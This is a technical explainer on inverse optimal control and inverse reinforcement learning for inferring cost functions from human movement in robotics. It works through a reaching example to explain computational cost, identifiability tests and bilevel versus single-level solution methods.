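# Inferring Cost Functions from Human Behaviour in Robotics: Making the Computation Tractable

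## The inverse problem and why it is expensive

Inverse optimal control is the problem of using recordings of a person's movements to infer what they are trying to achieve. The answer is a cost function, a rule that scores every possible movement. Lower scores are better, and the recorded movements should score lowest or nearly so. The name comes from control engineering. Machine-learning researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning and usually write of a reward function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success with a remote-controlled helicopter. Researchers recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight, then used the resulting reward function to teach the helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

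The obvious way to infer a cost function is to guess one, compute the best movement under it, compare that movement with the recording, adjust the guess and repeat. This is slow because each new guess requires computing the best movement again, which is a substantial planning problem for an arm, a car or a walking body. Much of the research in the field is about avoiding this repeated planning.

### States, actions and the two problems

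A state is a description of the body and its surroundings at one instant. For an arm, the joint angles and velocities are enough. An action is what the person or robot does at that instant, such as applying a torque at the elbow. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state, or sometimes only the probabilities of possible next states, from the present state and action. A movement is a sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a recorded movement of a person doing the task. Many recordings contain only the states, because cameras capture positions but not torques.

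Most methods write the cost as a weighted sum of candidate terms,

C(s, w) = w₁C₁(s) + w₂C₂(s) + … + wₖCₖ(s),

where s is the movement and the weights w set how much each term counts. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, used five terms for a reaching arm: joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and the rate of change of torque. The forward problem takes the weights as given and asks for the cheapest movement that obeys the dynamics and gets from the start to the goal. The inverse problem takes the demonstrations as given and asks for the weights.

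The weights can be inferred only if different weights produce visibly different movements, as they do on the simulated two-joint arm of Bečanović and colleagues. With all the weight on torque, the arm first swings backwards and gains speed from gravity. With all the weight on hand velocity, the hand travels to the same goal in a straight line.

A robot could copy the person's policy, the rule that maps each state to an action, but a cost function can remain valid in situations where the copy would fail. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane position and much else. Traffic is different each time, so replaying a recorded trajectory would not work, but the trade-offs still apply. Arora and Doshi add that a slight change in the dynamics, such as a different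 noise level, can make a copied policy unusable while the reward function stays valid. Engineers also cannot easily write down how much weight each consideration should get. Abbeel and Ng remarked that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, list the modelling of human and animal behaviour among the uses where the cost is of interest for its own sake.

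The argument for transfer holds only if the recovered cost is right in situations outside the recordings, which is a stronger requirement than reproducing the recordings.

### Where the problem came from

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed the original version of the problem, which was to find all the cost functions (then called performance indices) for which a given control law is optimal. He analysed it completely for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable. According to a course timeline from McGill (2024), the next step came in 1994, when Boyd and colleagues characterised the general linear-quadratic case.

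Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the question into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. They described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal and found that this set is large. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng relaxed the goal. Their algorithm looks for a policy that does about as well as the expert on the expert's unknown reward, and they stated that it may never recover that reward.

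Researchers studying human movement had meanwhile been designing cost functions by hand, such as minimum jerk and minimum torque change, and checking whether limb movements minimised them. Bečanović and colleagues credit Mombaur, Truong and Laumond, who transferred human walking to a humanoid robot in 2010, with popularising the inverse approach for human motion.

### A reach that stops short of its target

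One small example carries most of the ideas. A hand starts at 0 and reaches along a line towards a target at a = 2. It stops at y. The cost is

θy² + (y − a)².

The term θy² represents the effort of reaching far, and (y − a)² represents the miss. The weight θ sets how much effort counts relative to accuracy, and its true value is 1.

Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero solves the forward problem. This gives 2θy + 2(y − a) = 0, so the best stopping point is y = a/(1 + θ). With θ = 1 and a = 2, the best stopping point is y = 1, halfway to the target. In the inverse problem, an observer who sees a noise-free stop at y = 1 solves the same equation for θ and gets θ = a/y − 1 = 1.

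The example also shows the advantage of learning a cost over copying a policy. If the target moves to 4, a robot that has learned "stop at 1" still stops at 1, while a robot that has learned θ = 1 stops at 2, as the person would.

Setting the derivative to zero is the simplest case of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations and inequalities that a best movement must satisfy when constraints are present. Suppose a wall keeps the hand from going past 0.8. The conditions bring in an extra number μ, called a multiplier, which measures how strongly the cost pulls the hand against the wall:

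- the slope balances: 2θy + 2(y − a) + μ = 0;
- the hand respects the wall: y ≤ 0.8;
- the wall can only push back: μ ≥ 0;
- the wall pushes only on contact: μ(0.8 − y) = 0.

With θ = 1, the solution is y = 0.8 and μ = 0.8. For a real arm, the dynamics enter as equality constraints with their own multipliers, and the slope condition becomes one equation for each number that describes the movement. A minimum must satisfy the KKT conditions, but a saddle point or a maximum can satisfy them too. In this example the cost curves upwards everywhere, so the single solution is the minimum.

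### People who are only roughly optimal

Nobody stops at exactly the same point twice. The usual way to allow for this is the Boltzmann model, which assumes that a person picks a movement with a probability that falls off exponentially with its cost:

p(y | θ) = exp(−β × cost(y, θ)) / Z(θ).

The rationality coefficient β measures how strongly the person favours low-cost movements. At β = 0 every movement is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the lowest-cost one. The partition function Z is the sum, or integral, of exp(−β × cost) over all possible movements, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived this kind of distribution from the principle of maximum entropy and applied it to real driving data, which they described as noisy and imperfect. Their version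 absorbs β into the scale of the cost. One formula in Arora and Doshi divides by β instead of multiplying by it as here.

For the reaching example, the model gives a bell curve of stopping points centred on a/(1 + θ), with variance 1/(2β(1 + θ)). At θ = 1, the stopping points scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when β = 1 and 0.05 when β = 100.

Z depends on θ, so it cannot be dropped from the inference as a constant. Without Z, the score of a stop at 1 is exp(−β(θ + 1)), which grows as θ shrinks. The same happens for any other stop away from 0, so an observer who allows only non-negative weights would conclude from nearly every recording that the weight on effort is zero. Dividing by Z corrects this, because a small θ also lowers the cost of the other movements and so increases Z.

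### Where the computing time goes

The cost of the guess-and-compare method comes mostly from repeated forward solves. Its usual name is the bilevel method, since an outer search over weights encloses an inner search over movements. A rough count is

total time ≈ outer steps × demonstrations × time per forward solve.

If each of 200 outer steps requires a half-second solve for each of 10 demonstrations, the solves take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Ten repeats of the same reach would need only one solve per step, so the number of solves per step depends on how many distinct start-goal pairs there are.

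The number of outer steps grows quickly. Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach* that the outer search often uses derivative-free methods, which find a direction of improvement by trying out weights, and each trial requires another set of forward solves. A plain grid search needs even more trials, since five cost terms leave four free weights once one of them fixes the scale, and ten values for each make 10,000 candidates.

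The time each forward solve takes depends on how many joints the body has. Arora and Doshi note that the forward solve takes up most of each iteration and that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. A two-joint arm has four variables (two angles and two velocities), so dividing each into 100 levels gives 10⁸ states. A seven-joint arm has fourteen, which gives 10²⁸ states, too many for any computer to tabulate. Trajectory optimisers avoid the table by improving one movement at a time, but they may settle on a movement that is better than similar ones without being the best overall.

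Measured computation times for arm movements are more manageable. For a simulated reach lasting 1.2 seconds, divided into 120 time steps, the bilevel method of Bečanović and colleagues took 8.24 seconds on average. On recorded human pointing movements, Dahmani and colleagues measured 100.2 seconds for the bilevel method and 26.7 seconds for their faster alternative. These times are acceptable for offline analysis but too long for a robot that has to update its model of a person during a shared task. Walking would probably take longer to analyse because it involves far more joints.

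Methods that use probabilities, unlike the others, must also compute the partition function Z. In the reaching example, Z is an integral over one number and has a closed form. For a whole movement, it runs over every possible trajectory, and the space of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. If each joint of the two-joint arm can take ten levels of acceleration at each of the 120 time steps, there are 100 choices per step and 10²⁴⁰ possible movements. A method can avoid enumerating them when the problem is small and finite, or when the cost has a convenient shape. Otherwise it has to approximate Z. A single forward solve is not enough, because it finds only the lowest-cost movement, and Z also depends on the costs of all the others.

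The discussion so far has assumed that a computer can predict where an action leads. When the dynamics are unknown, the robot has to try actions, in the world or in a simulator that it can only sample, before it can plan under even one candidate cost. In the worst case, the number of trials grows exponentially with the length of the task. On hardware, each trial also takes real time and wears the machine. A probabilistic method may need fresh samples to estimate Z for every cost it considers, which multiplies the number of trials.

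### How far the hardness results reach

Papers on fast methods often open by noting that bilevel problems are NP-hard. The 2025 text of *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* informally defines P as the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, and NP as those where an algorithm can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for one, or proved that none exists.

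The result holds even for linear-linear bilevel problems, where the outer and inner problems both have linear objectives and constraints. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, credit Jeroslow with the first proof and strengthen the result. They show that deciding whether the best value reaches a given threshold is NP-complete (NP-hard and in NP) even with a single outer variable and every variable between 0 and 1. Their construction encodes any number of yes-or-no choices in the base-3 digits of that outer variable. Having few outer variables therefore does not make bilevel problems tractable in general, so a cost with a single unknown weight is not guaranteed to be easy to infer.

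But the result applies to exact, global solutions to the worst instances of a particular class. Sugishita and Carvalho also report that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of inner variables or inner constraints is fixed, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a local optimum in their single-variable case. The theorem also does not carry over directly to inverse optimal control, because the outer variable in their instances shifts the inner constraints, whereas the unknown weights in inverse optimal control are in the inner cost.

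In *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) studied how to recover the parameters of a convex optimisation problem from noisy measurements of its solutions. Their bilevel formulation is statistically consistent, meaning that its estimates converge on the right answer as data accumulate, but it is NP-hard. They gave two numerical algorithms that are also consistent, and these improved on existing methods in experiments with synthetic and real data.

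The worst case is even harder when the cost functions are curved. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) proves that bilevel problems built from polynomials are one level above NP in the standard hierarchy of difficulty, and concludes that the inner problem needs some form of regularity. The reaching example is also a bilevel problem, but its inner problem is regular. Each θ ≥ 0 has exactly one best stopping point, which varies smoothly with θ, and the bilevel problem can be solved with one line of algebra.

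The inverse problem is relatively easy when it is small and finite, the dynamics are known, and the observer knows the person's whole policy. The observer then has no need to search for the best behaviour, because the policy already specifies it. Ng and Russell showed that finding a suitable reward in this case reduces to a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. But the programme takes longer to solve as the number of states grows, and in continuous spaces, as Kamoutsi and colleagues point out, it becomes infinite-dimensional and so intractable without approximation.

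Complexity class is a poor guide to running time. A polynomial method is useless on 10²⁸ states, while an NP-hard formulation can yield a good answer in seconds if the inner problem is well behaved and a local optimum is good enough. Proven upper bounds can also be very loose. Abbeel and Ng bounded the number of iterations of their algorithm, each of which requires one forward solve. The leading factor of their bound is k/((1 − γ)²ε²), where k is the number of features, γ the discount on future reward and ε the tolerated error. In their test on a 128 by 128 grid, with k = 64 and γ = 0.99, that factor is 640,000/ε², but their plotted convergence curves span only 30 iterations.

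### Difficulties that a faster computer would not remove

Ambiguity is one of two other obstacles that often get confused with computing time. Many costs fit the same behaviour. An all-zero cost makes every movement optimal, so it explains any recording. Behaviour also doesn't reveal the overall scale of a cost. If both terms of the reaching example have free weights, w₁y² + w₂(y − a)², then the weights (1, 1) and (5, 5) predict the same stop at 1, which is why the example fixes the second weight at 1. Constraints can hide the cost too. With the wall at 0.8, a person with θ = 1 stops at the wall, but so does anyone with θ between 0 and 1.5. More recordings of the same reach would not narrow that range, even if they were perfect and analysed instantly, but moving the wall or the target would help.

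The other obstacle is lack of data, and more recordings of the same reach do help with that. Suppose the person follows the Boltzmann model with θ = 1 and β = 1. A single stop might easily fall at 0.8, and the noise-free formula would then return θ = 1.5. The average of 25 stops has a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts the estimate of θ within about 0.2 of the truth most of the time. For their own algorithm, Abbeel and Ng proved that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the expert's performance with probability 1 − δ. With 64 features, a shortfall of up to a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, that is about 100,000 demonstrations. Far fewer would probably be enough in practice. The bound depends on the number of features, not the number of states, so a bigger body does not by itself require more recordings.

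## Choosing the cost terms and testing whether data can separate them

An inverse method can only find costs that its terms can express. If a person steers a cup around a laptop and no term measures the distance to the laptop, no setting of the weights will explain the detour. Including more terms makes this failure less likely, but each one adds an unknown weight, and terms that favour similar movements are hard to tell apart. An engineer can check for many of these problems before running an outer search.

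### Hand-chosen terms, Gaussian processes and neural networks

Most studies of human movement take a short list of cost terms from earlier work on motor control, such as joint velocity, torque and jerk. The cost is a weighted sum of these terms, which keeps the algebra simple, and each weight has a physical meaning. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied seven such terms to recordings of 15 people pointing at a bar from five starting postures.

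Even a short list of cost terms can produce many unknown weights. Mehrdad and colleagues let the weights change during the reach, with a new set of seven roughly every two samples, so a movement of 100 samples has about 350 weights. With a separate cost for each person and posture, the average joint-angle error was 9.59°, compared with 15.44° for an earlier study's fixed weights on the same recordings. The earlier weights also came from a different algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of letting weights vary. For a single cost shared by everyone, they report a 27.65% reduction in error, but their posture-by-posture errors average about 12.5°, a reduction closer to 20%. Joint acceleration dominated the inferred costs throughout. With so many weights, a good fit to the movement is weak evidence that each weight is right.

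A Gaussian process removes the need to list cost terms in advance. It treats the cost as an unknown smooth function, with a joint Gaussian distribution over its values in which similar states tend to have similar costs. It also estimates the uncertainty in the cost, which grows away from the demonstrated states. The usual exact computation factorises an n × n matrix for n states. The work grows as n³, so ten times as many states take about a thousand times as long.

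A neural network can handle more data and can take camera images as input. Its gradients take little computation, but the forward problem may become harder because the learned cost can have many local minima. The individual weights also no longer have a fixed meaning, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function.

Flexible models can also learn a cost that only favours repeating the recording. If the person in the reaching example stops at 1 for a target at 2, a network or a Gaussian process can represent the cost (y − 1)². This cost fits the recording perfectly but fails when the target moves, just as a copied policy would. One compromise is to learn the terms with a network, freeze them and then fit only their linear weights. The tests below then apply to those weights.

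### Changes to the cost that leave behaviour alone

Behaviour doesn't determine the overall scale of a cost, so every method needs a rule for fixing it. Setting the accuracy weight to 1, as in the reaching example, works unless the person doesn't care about accuracy at all. Another common rule requires non-negative weights that sum to one, which turns (1, 1) into (0.5, 0.5) and rules out the all-zero cost. *3DIOC* (2024), which deals with linear systems, minimises the condition number of the weight matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Where several costs fit, this rule picks the most evenly balanced one, so that balance isn't evidence about the person.

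The Boltzmann model doesn't remove the ambiguity. Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can estimate only the product of β and the weights from the scatter of the movements.

A term's weight also depends on its units, so a large weight need not mean an important term. Expressing torque in different units, for example, changes its weight without changing the cost. Multiplying each weight by the typical size of its term gives a fairer comparison of the terms' importance.

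Potential-based shaping is a less obvious way to change a cost without changing behaviour. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to the cost of every step, where γ is the discount factor. When the discounted costs are added up, the intermediate values cancel in pairs. What remains is γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(initial state), with T the number of steps. If every candidate movement has the same start, end and duration, that is a constant, and the ranking of movements stays the same.

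Net work against gravity is a physical example. It is the same for every path between two fixed postures, so recordings of that reach carry no information about its weight in the cost function. Mehrdad and colleagues analysed an experiment in which the target was a vertical bar and the hand could finish at any height, so this work would differ between movements. The hand's stopping point is also free in the reaching example. Shaping with Φ = y² and no discount adds y² to the total cost there, which raises θ from 1 to 2 and moves the best stopping point from 1 to 2/3. Shaping is harmless in that example only if Φ has the same value wherever the hand may stop.

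The dynamics can also leave a cost ambiguous. Jean and Maslovskaya (2019), in *Injectivity of the inverse optimal control problem for control-affine systems*, asked when a set of optimal trajectories determines a quadratic cost uniquely. For a special class of systems whose dynamics are linear in the actions, they worked out the cases in which the trajectories do not determine a unique cost.

### The rank test

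The KKT stationarity condition is linear in the weights and multipliers, even when the cost terms and constraints are complicated functions of the movement. Its coefficients therefore form a matrix with one column for each cost term and each active constraint, and one row for each variable that describes the movement. Each additional demonstration adds rows, as well as columns for its own multipliers.

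The weights and multipliers that satisfy the conditions form the null space of this matrix, the set of vectors that it sends to zero. With exact data, the dimension of the null space gives the answer:

- If it is zero, no weights make all the demonstrations optimal.
- If it is one, the weights are identifiable up to scale, provided they also have allowable signs.
- If it is two or more, the demonstrations may be compatible with costs that genuinely differ.

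Suppose the reaching example gets a third term, a habit of stopping at 1 wherever the target is:

w₁y² + w₂(y − a)² + w₃(y − 1)².

The slopes of the effort, accuracy and habit terms are 2y, 2(y − a) and 2(y − 1). A stop at y = 1 for a target at a = 2 gives the row (2, −2, 0). The condition is then 2w₁ − 2w₂ = 0, so the effort and accuracy weights must be equal, but the habit weight can take any value and the null space has two dimensions. The habit weight still affects predictions for other targets. For a target at 4, the predicted stop is 2 with weights of (1, 1, 0) and about 1.67 with (1, 1, 1).

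If the person stops at 2 when the target is at 4, the new row is (4, −4, 2). Together the two rows force w₃ = 0, so only multiples of (1, 1, 0) remain as possible weights. More stops at 1 for the original target would only repeat the row (2, −2, 0) and add no new constraint.

The same test shows why the cost couldn't be recovered when the hand was against the wall in the previous section. With the two original terms, a target at 2 and the hand against the wall at 0.8, the row is (1.6, −2.4, 1), where the last column belongs to the multiplier μ. One equation can't determine three unknowns up to scale. If the target moves to 1, the person stops at 0.5, clear of the wall, and the row becomes (1, −1, 0), so the ratio of the two weights is 1.

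The matrix is bigger for a real arm. The two-joint reach that Bečanović and colleagues simulated over 120 time steps has roughly 700 numbers describing the movement, just under 500 multipliers, and five weights. A standard decomposition easily handles a matrix of that size, and the test requires no forward solves.

For linear systems with quadratic costs, researchers have turned the rank test into conditions on the recordings. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) gives a check based on whether there are enough linearly independent trajectories. The matrix in *3DIOC* has mN rows and ½(m² + m + p² + p) columns for m inputs, p outputs and N time steps. With 7 inputs and 14 outputs, it has 133 columns. To leave only the scale undetermined, the matrix must have rank 132, which requires at least 19 time steps. Adding steps doesn't guarantee this rank, because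 the recordings must also be varied enough.

Sometimes the robot sees only part of a movement. Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations*, built a "recovery matrix" that shows whether the observed part is enough to recover the weights, wherever it starts. Their method worked poorly when the trajectory was close to zero, because rounding errors affected the matrix even after normalisation. A body at rest at its goal may satisfy the optimality conditions for many costs, so a long recording of it can contain little information about the weights.

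### Small singular values

Exact rank is of limited use with measured data, because noise changes every row slightly and, with enough rows, usually leaves no exact null space. Singular values are more informative. They measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and a value of zero marks a direction in the null space. If one singular value is near zero and the rest are well above the noise, the data identify the weights up to scale. If several are near zero, weights that differ by more than scale can fit the data about equally well. The columns need comparable units before this test, since rescaling a term changes the singular values.

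The reaching example shows how much this matters. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1, 0). The person reaches for the target at 2 and stops at 1.1, which is 0.1 past the usual stop, then falls 0.1 short of the usual stop on another reach. The table gives the second-largest singular value for exact stops and, for the inexact stops, the weights that solve the conditions, scaled so that w₂ = 1.

| Target of the other reach | Exact stop | Second singular value | Weights from inexact stops |
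|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2 again | 1 | 0 | (1, 1, −2) |
| 4 | 2 | 0.86 | (0.75, 1, 0.75) |
| 10 | 5 | 1.38 | (0.79, 1, 0.32) |
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | (0.83, 1, −0.17) |

With the other target at 4, exact stops would identify the weights, but errors of 0.1 are enough to produce a large, spurious habit weight. The errors change the matrix by 0.49 in its most affected direction, which is more than half of the 0.86 that separates the terms. A target at 0 works best of the four. Effort and accuracy both favour staying at 0, so only the habit could pull the stop away from it. An experimenter can use predicted stops to compare the targets before recording anyone.

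Repeating the target at 2 is particularly misleading because the noise makes the two rows different, so the matrix appears to identify the weights as (1, 1, −2). With these weights, the cost y² + (y − 2)² − 2(y − 1)² equals 2 for every y, so no stopping point is better than any other. Requiring non-negative weights would rule out these weights. *Projected Inverse Optimal Control* (Colombel, 2023) accordingly treats feasibility and identifiability as separate conditions.

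Colombel, Daney and Charpillet applied singular value decomposition to the KKT conditions of human-motion models in *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* (2022). They simulated movements with known weights, varied the noise, the model and the experimental conditions, and used the matrices to judge whether the recovered weights were reliable. Bečanović and colleagues cite this work for the finding that directly minimising violations of the optimality conditions leads to large errors in both weights and trajectories at noise of just 0.1°.

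A method that tolerates noise can still return the wrong weights when cost terms are correlated. In simulations, Bečanović and colleagues recovered some trajectories well with weights far from the true ones. They attributed this to correlated terms such as joint velocity and joint jerk, and suggested training on more than one movement. The rank test implies that the extra movements should be ones for which the correlated terms diverge. If the robot's task includes no such movement, the ambiguity does little harm to the robot's predictions, and the engineer can drop one of the terms. The ambiguity still matters to a scientist who wants to know which quantity the nervous system regulates.

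### Whether the terms can represent the movement

A set of terms can pass the rank test and still be wrong. If the only terms are effort and accuracy, non-negative weights can reproduce any stop between 0 and the target but never an overshoot. If the person stops at 2.3 when the target is at 2, the model's nearest possible stop is 2, so its error is at least 0.3 whatever the weights.

Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, proposed a test of the cost terms themselves. For convex terms and constraints, they first solve a linear programme to check whether any weights make the observed movement exactly optimal. If none do, they look for the closest movement that is optimal under some weights. A large distance between the two movements means that the list of terms needs changing. This distance is a better measure than the size of the violation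 of the optimality conditions, because it has the units of the movement, whereas what counts as a small violation varies from problem to problem.

Finding the exact distance is itself a hard bilevel problem, but a local search gives an upper bound and a convex relaxation gives a lower one. In a test with 100 noisy two-dimensional points and five quadratic terms, the local search gave the true average distance, 4.09, and the relaxation gave a lower bound of 3.78. Minimising violations of the optimality conditions gave points 6.98 away on average, which would have made the terms look worse than they were. If the lower bound exceeds the error that an engineer can accept, there is no point in fitting weights. The lower bound requires quadratic terms and linear constraints, or at least polynomial ones, and the experiments were toy problems without human data.

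The test should cover several demonstrations at once. Suppose a person has the habit and stops at 1 for targets at 2 and 4. Effort and accuracy can explain either reach alone, with θ = 1 for the target at 2 and θ = 3 for the target at 4, but no single θ explains both. The best-fitting θ predicts stops at 0.6 and 1.2, a combined distance of about 0.45 from the observed stops. Adding the term (y − 1)² reduces that distance to zero.

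Adding terms never increases this distance, but it makes the weights harder to separate. A long enough list of terms will fit almost anything, so the two tests have to be used together. Colombel's doctoral thesis, *Analyse du mouvement humain pour l'assistance à la personne* (2022), proposes an algorithm for choosing the terms, but her 2023 slides still list that choice as an open problem.

### Corrections that the known terms cannot explain

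A robot working beside a person can also discover a missing term from the person's corrections. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider someone who pushes a robot arm away from its planned path. The robot works out how the push changed the values of its terms, then finds the smallest push that would have produced the same change. Its confidence that the known terms explain the correction is

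β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the actual push, u* the smallest equivalent one, k the number of dimensions of the action and λ the weight on the person's effort. Take k = 7, λ = 1 and a push with ‖u‖² = 4. If the smallest equivalent push has ‖u*‖² = 3.5, the confidence is 7. If the push hardly affected any known term, ‖u*‖² is near zero and the confidence falls to about 0.9. The robot then barely updates its weights, since the person was probably responding to something outside its terms.

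The formula comes from earlier research, to which Lourenço and colleagues added a way to tell a missing term from a learned term that has not moved with its object. Their simulated seven-joint arm had learned to keep its distance from a laptop and a vase, but not which term belonged to which object. When the laptop moved, the laptop term stayed at the old position. After a push near the new position, the robot shifted both the planned path and the corrected path back to where the laptop used to be. There, the correction reduced the laptop term from 20.13 to 18.6 and left the vase term at zero. The laptop term therefore explained the push, and the robot moved it to the new position. If neither term had explained the push after the shift, the robot would have asked the person to demonstrate a new term.

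This is a worked demonstration in simulation, without a measured success rate. It assumes that each push concerns only one term, and someone has to tune the threshold between high and low confidence beforehand. Low confidence can mean either that a term is missing or that the person's pushes don't follow the Boltzmann model, and Lourenço and colleagues leave open how a robot could tell which.

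## Matching predicted motion to observed motion

With the cost terms chosen, the natural way to fit their weights is to look for the ones whose predicted movements lie closest to the recorded movements. The bilevel method does this by minimising

E(w) = Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − ŝᵢ(w)‖²,

where sᵢ is the i-th demonstration and ŝᵢ(w) is the solution of the forward problem with the same start and goal. The outer search adjusts the weights until this total stops falling.

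The way distance between predicted and observed motion is defined affects the inferred cost function. Bečanović and colleagues compare joint angles only. A distance that also includes the actions requires measured or estimated torques. Squared joint-angle error gives a one-degree error the same weight at the shoulder and the elbow, although on an outstretched arm with two one-metre links, one degree at the shoulder moves the hand 3.5 cm and one degree at the elbow moves it 1.7 cm. The method also compares samples from the same instant, so a person who follows the predicted path a tenth of a second late appears to have strayed from it.

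### Least squares on the reaching example

In the reaching example, the predicted stop for a target at 2 is 2/(1 + θ). The sum of squares is smallest when this prediction equals the average observed stop ȳ, so the estimate is θ = 2/ȳ − 1. If the noise has zero mean, ȳ tends to 1 as the number of observed stops grows, and the estimate tends to the true value of 1. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq proved the same kind of consistency for the bilevel formulation of convex problems.

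Averaging the stops before solving for θ reduces bias. Stops at 0.8 and 1.2 average 1, which gives θ = 1. Solving for θ separately at each stop gives 1.5 and 0.67, which average 1.08, and more reaches with the same scatter would not remove the excess. Least squares still has a small bias of this kind in small samples, roughly 2σ²/n for n stops with standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.5 and 25 stops, the bias is 0.02, a tenth of the estimate's typical error.

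The same θ has to fit reaches to different targets. Suppose the person stops at 1.1 for a target at 2 and at 1.9 for a target at 4. Fitting each reach separately gives θ = 0.82 and θ = 1.11. Fitting both together by least squares gives θ = 1.04, which puts the predicted stops at 0.98 and 1.96. The longer reach has more influence because its predicted stop moves twice as far for the same change in θ.

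All of this assumes the noise has zero mean. If the person always stops 0.1 short, the estimate tends to 1.22, and recording more reaches does not correct the error.

### Searching without derivatives

Mombaur, Truong and Laumond's 2010 study of walking used a derivative-free search to choose the weights, running a numerical optimal-control solver for each set it tried. The solver returns a movement but no formula for how that movement changes with the weights. Estimating the derivative by changing one weight slightly and solving again can be unreliable, because each solution is accurate only to within a tolerance. If the predicted stop in the reaching example is uncertain by 0.0001 and the change in θ is also 0.0001, the error in the estimated derivative can be as large as 1, while the true derivative at θ = 1 is −0.5. A derivative-free search compares the total error at weights that are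 further apart, so small solver errors affect the comparison less.

This kind of search also works with almost any forward solver, including one that handles joint limits or foot contacts. Mombaur and Olivier (2015) applied it to a recording of a person running on a treadmill at 10 km/h, using a body model with 25 degrees of freedom.

The drawback is the number of forward solves. In *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013) counted them on three simulated systems, with 50 trials each. Every trial used one noise-free recording and the correct cost terms.

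| System | Forward solves | Total time | Error in the weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear system with quadratic cost | 129 | 280 s | 0.070 |
| Unicycle steering | 133 | 448 s | 0.033 |
| Elastic rod held at both ends | 71 | 95 s | 0.034 |

These systems are far simpler than a running body. Johnson and colleagues used the basic Nelder-Mead search, which moves a small cluster of trial weights towards lower error, and they acknowledge that Mombaur's group discussed higher-performance algorithms. The counts may therefore be higher than the original method requires.

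The predicted movements matched the recordings almost perfectly, with squared errors of about 10⁻⁵, yet the weights were still visibly wrong. Near the best weights, the error changes so little that the search can barely reduce it further. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which matches the accumulated value of each cost term instead of the movement, needed only 5 to 28 forward solves on the same systems, but its weight errors were 0.17 to 0.89. A method that minimises violations of the optimality conditions needed no forward solves and took 1 to 4 seconds.

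### Differentiating the forward solution

The optimality conditions provide the missing derivative. Write the forward problem's KKT equations as K(s, ν, w) = 0, where ν stands for the multipliers. If the weights change slightly, the best movement and its multipliers must change in a way that keeps K at zero. To first order, this means

[∂K/∂(s, ν)] × d(s, ν)/dw = −∂K/∂w.

This is a set of linear equations for the unknown derivatives. The implicit function theorem guarantees a unique solution when the matrix on the left is invertible. The matrix contains the curvature of the cost and constraints and the slopes of the constraints. For the two-joint reach of Bečanović and colleagues, it has about 1,200 rows and most of its entries are zero. Factorising it once gives the derivatives with respect to every weight, whereas finite differences with four free weights would require at least four extra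 forward solves. The chain rule then turns the derivative of the movement into the derivative of the total error.

For the reaching example, K is 2θy + 2(y − a), and the linear equation is (2 + 2θ) × dy/dθ = −2y, so the derivative is −y/(1 + θ). Suppose the observed stop is 1 and the search starts at θ = 0.5, where the predicted stop is 1.333 and the derivative is −0.889. The Gauss-Newton method treats the prediction as a straight line with that slope and moves to where the line reaches 1, which gives θ = 0.875. The next two steps give 0.992 and 0.99997. Each step requires one forward solve and one easy linear solve.

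The derivative also shows which weights the recordings cannot determine. In the example with a habit of stopping at 1, the derivative of the stopping point y with respect to the habit weight is (1 − y)/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃). This is zero when the target is at 2 and effort and accuracy have equal weights. A gradient search then returns its starting guess for the habit weight.

The approach still requires solving the full forward problem for every set of weights. Bečanović and colleagues said it could be useful in many cases, but they chose to drop this inner loop.

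### Solving for weights and movements together

A bilevel search spends most of its time computing accurate movements for weights it then discards. The single-level reformulation avoids this by solving for the weights, movements and multipliers together in one optimisation problem. It minimises the same distance to the recordings, with the KKT equations as constraints.

In the reaching example, the problem is to choose θ and y together to minimise (y − 1)² subject to 2θy + 2(y − 2) = 0. Halfway through, the optimiser might be at θ = 0.9 and y = 1.02, which doesn't satisfy the equation, but the equation only has to hold at the end. Only the fitted movement has to satisfy the optimality conditions, so the recording can be noisy.

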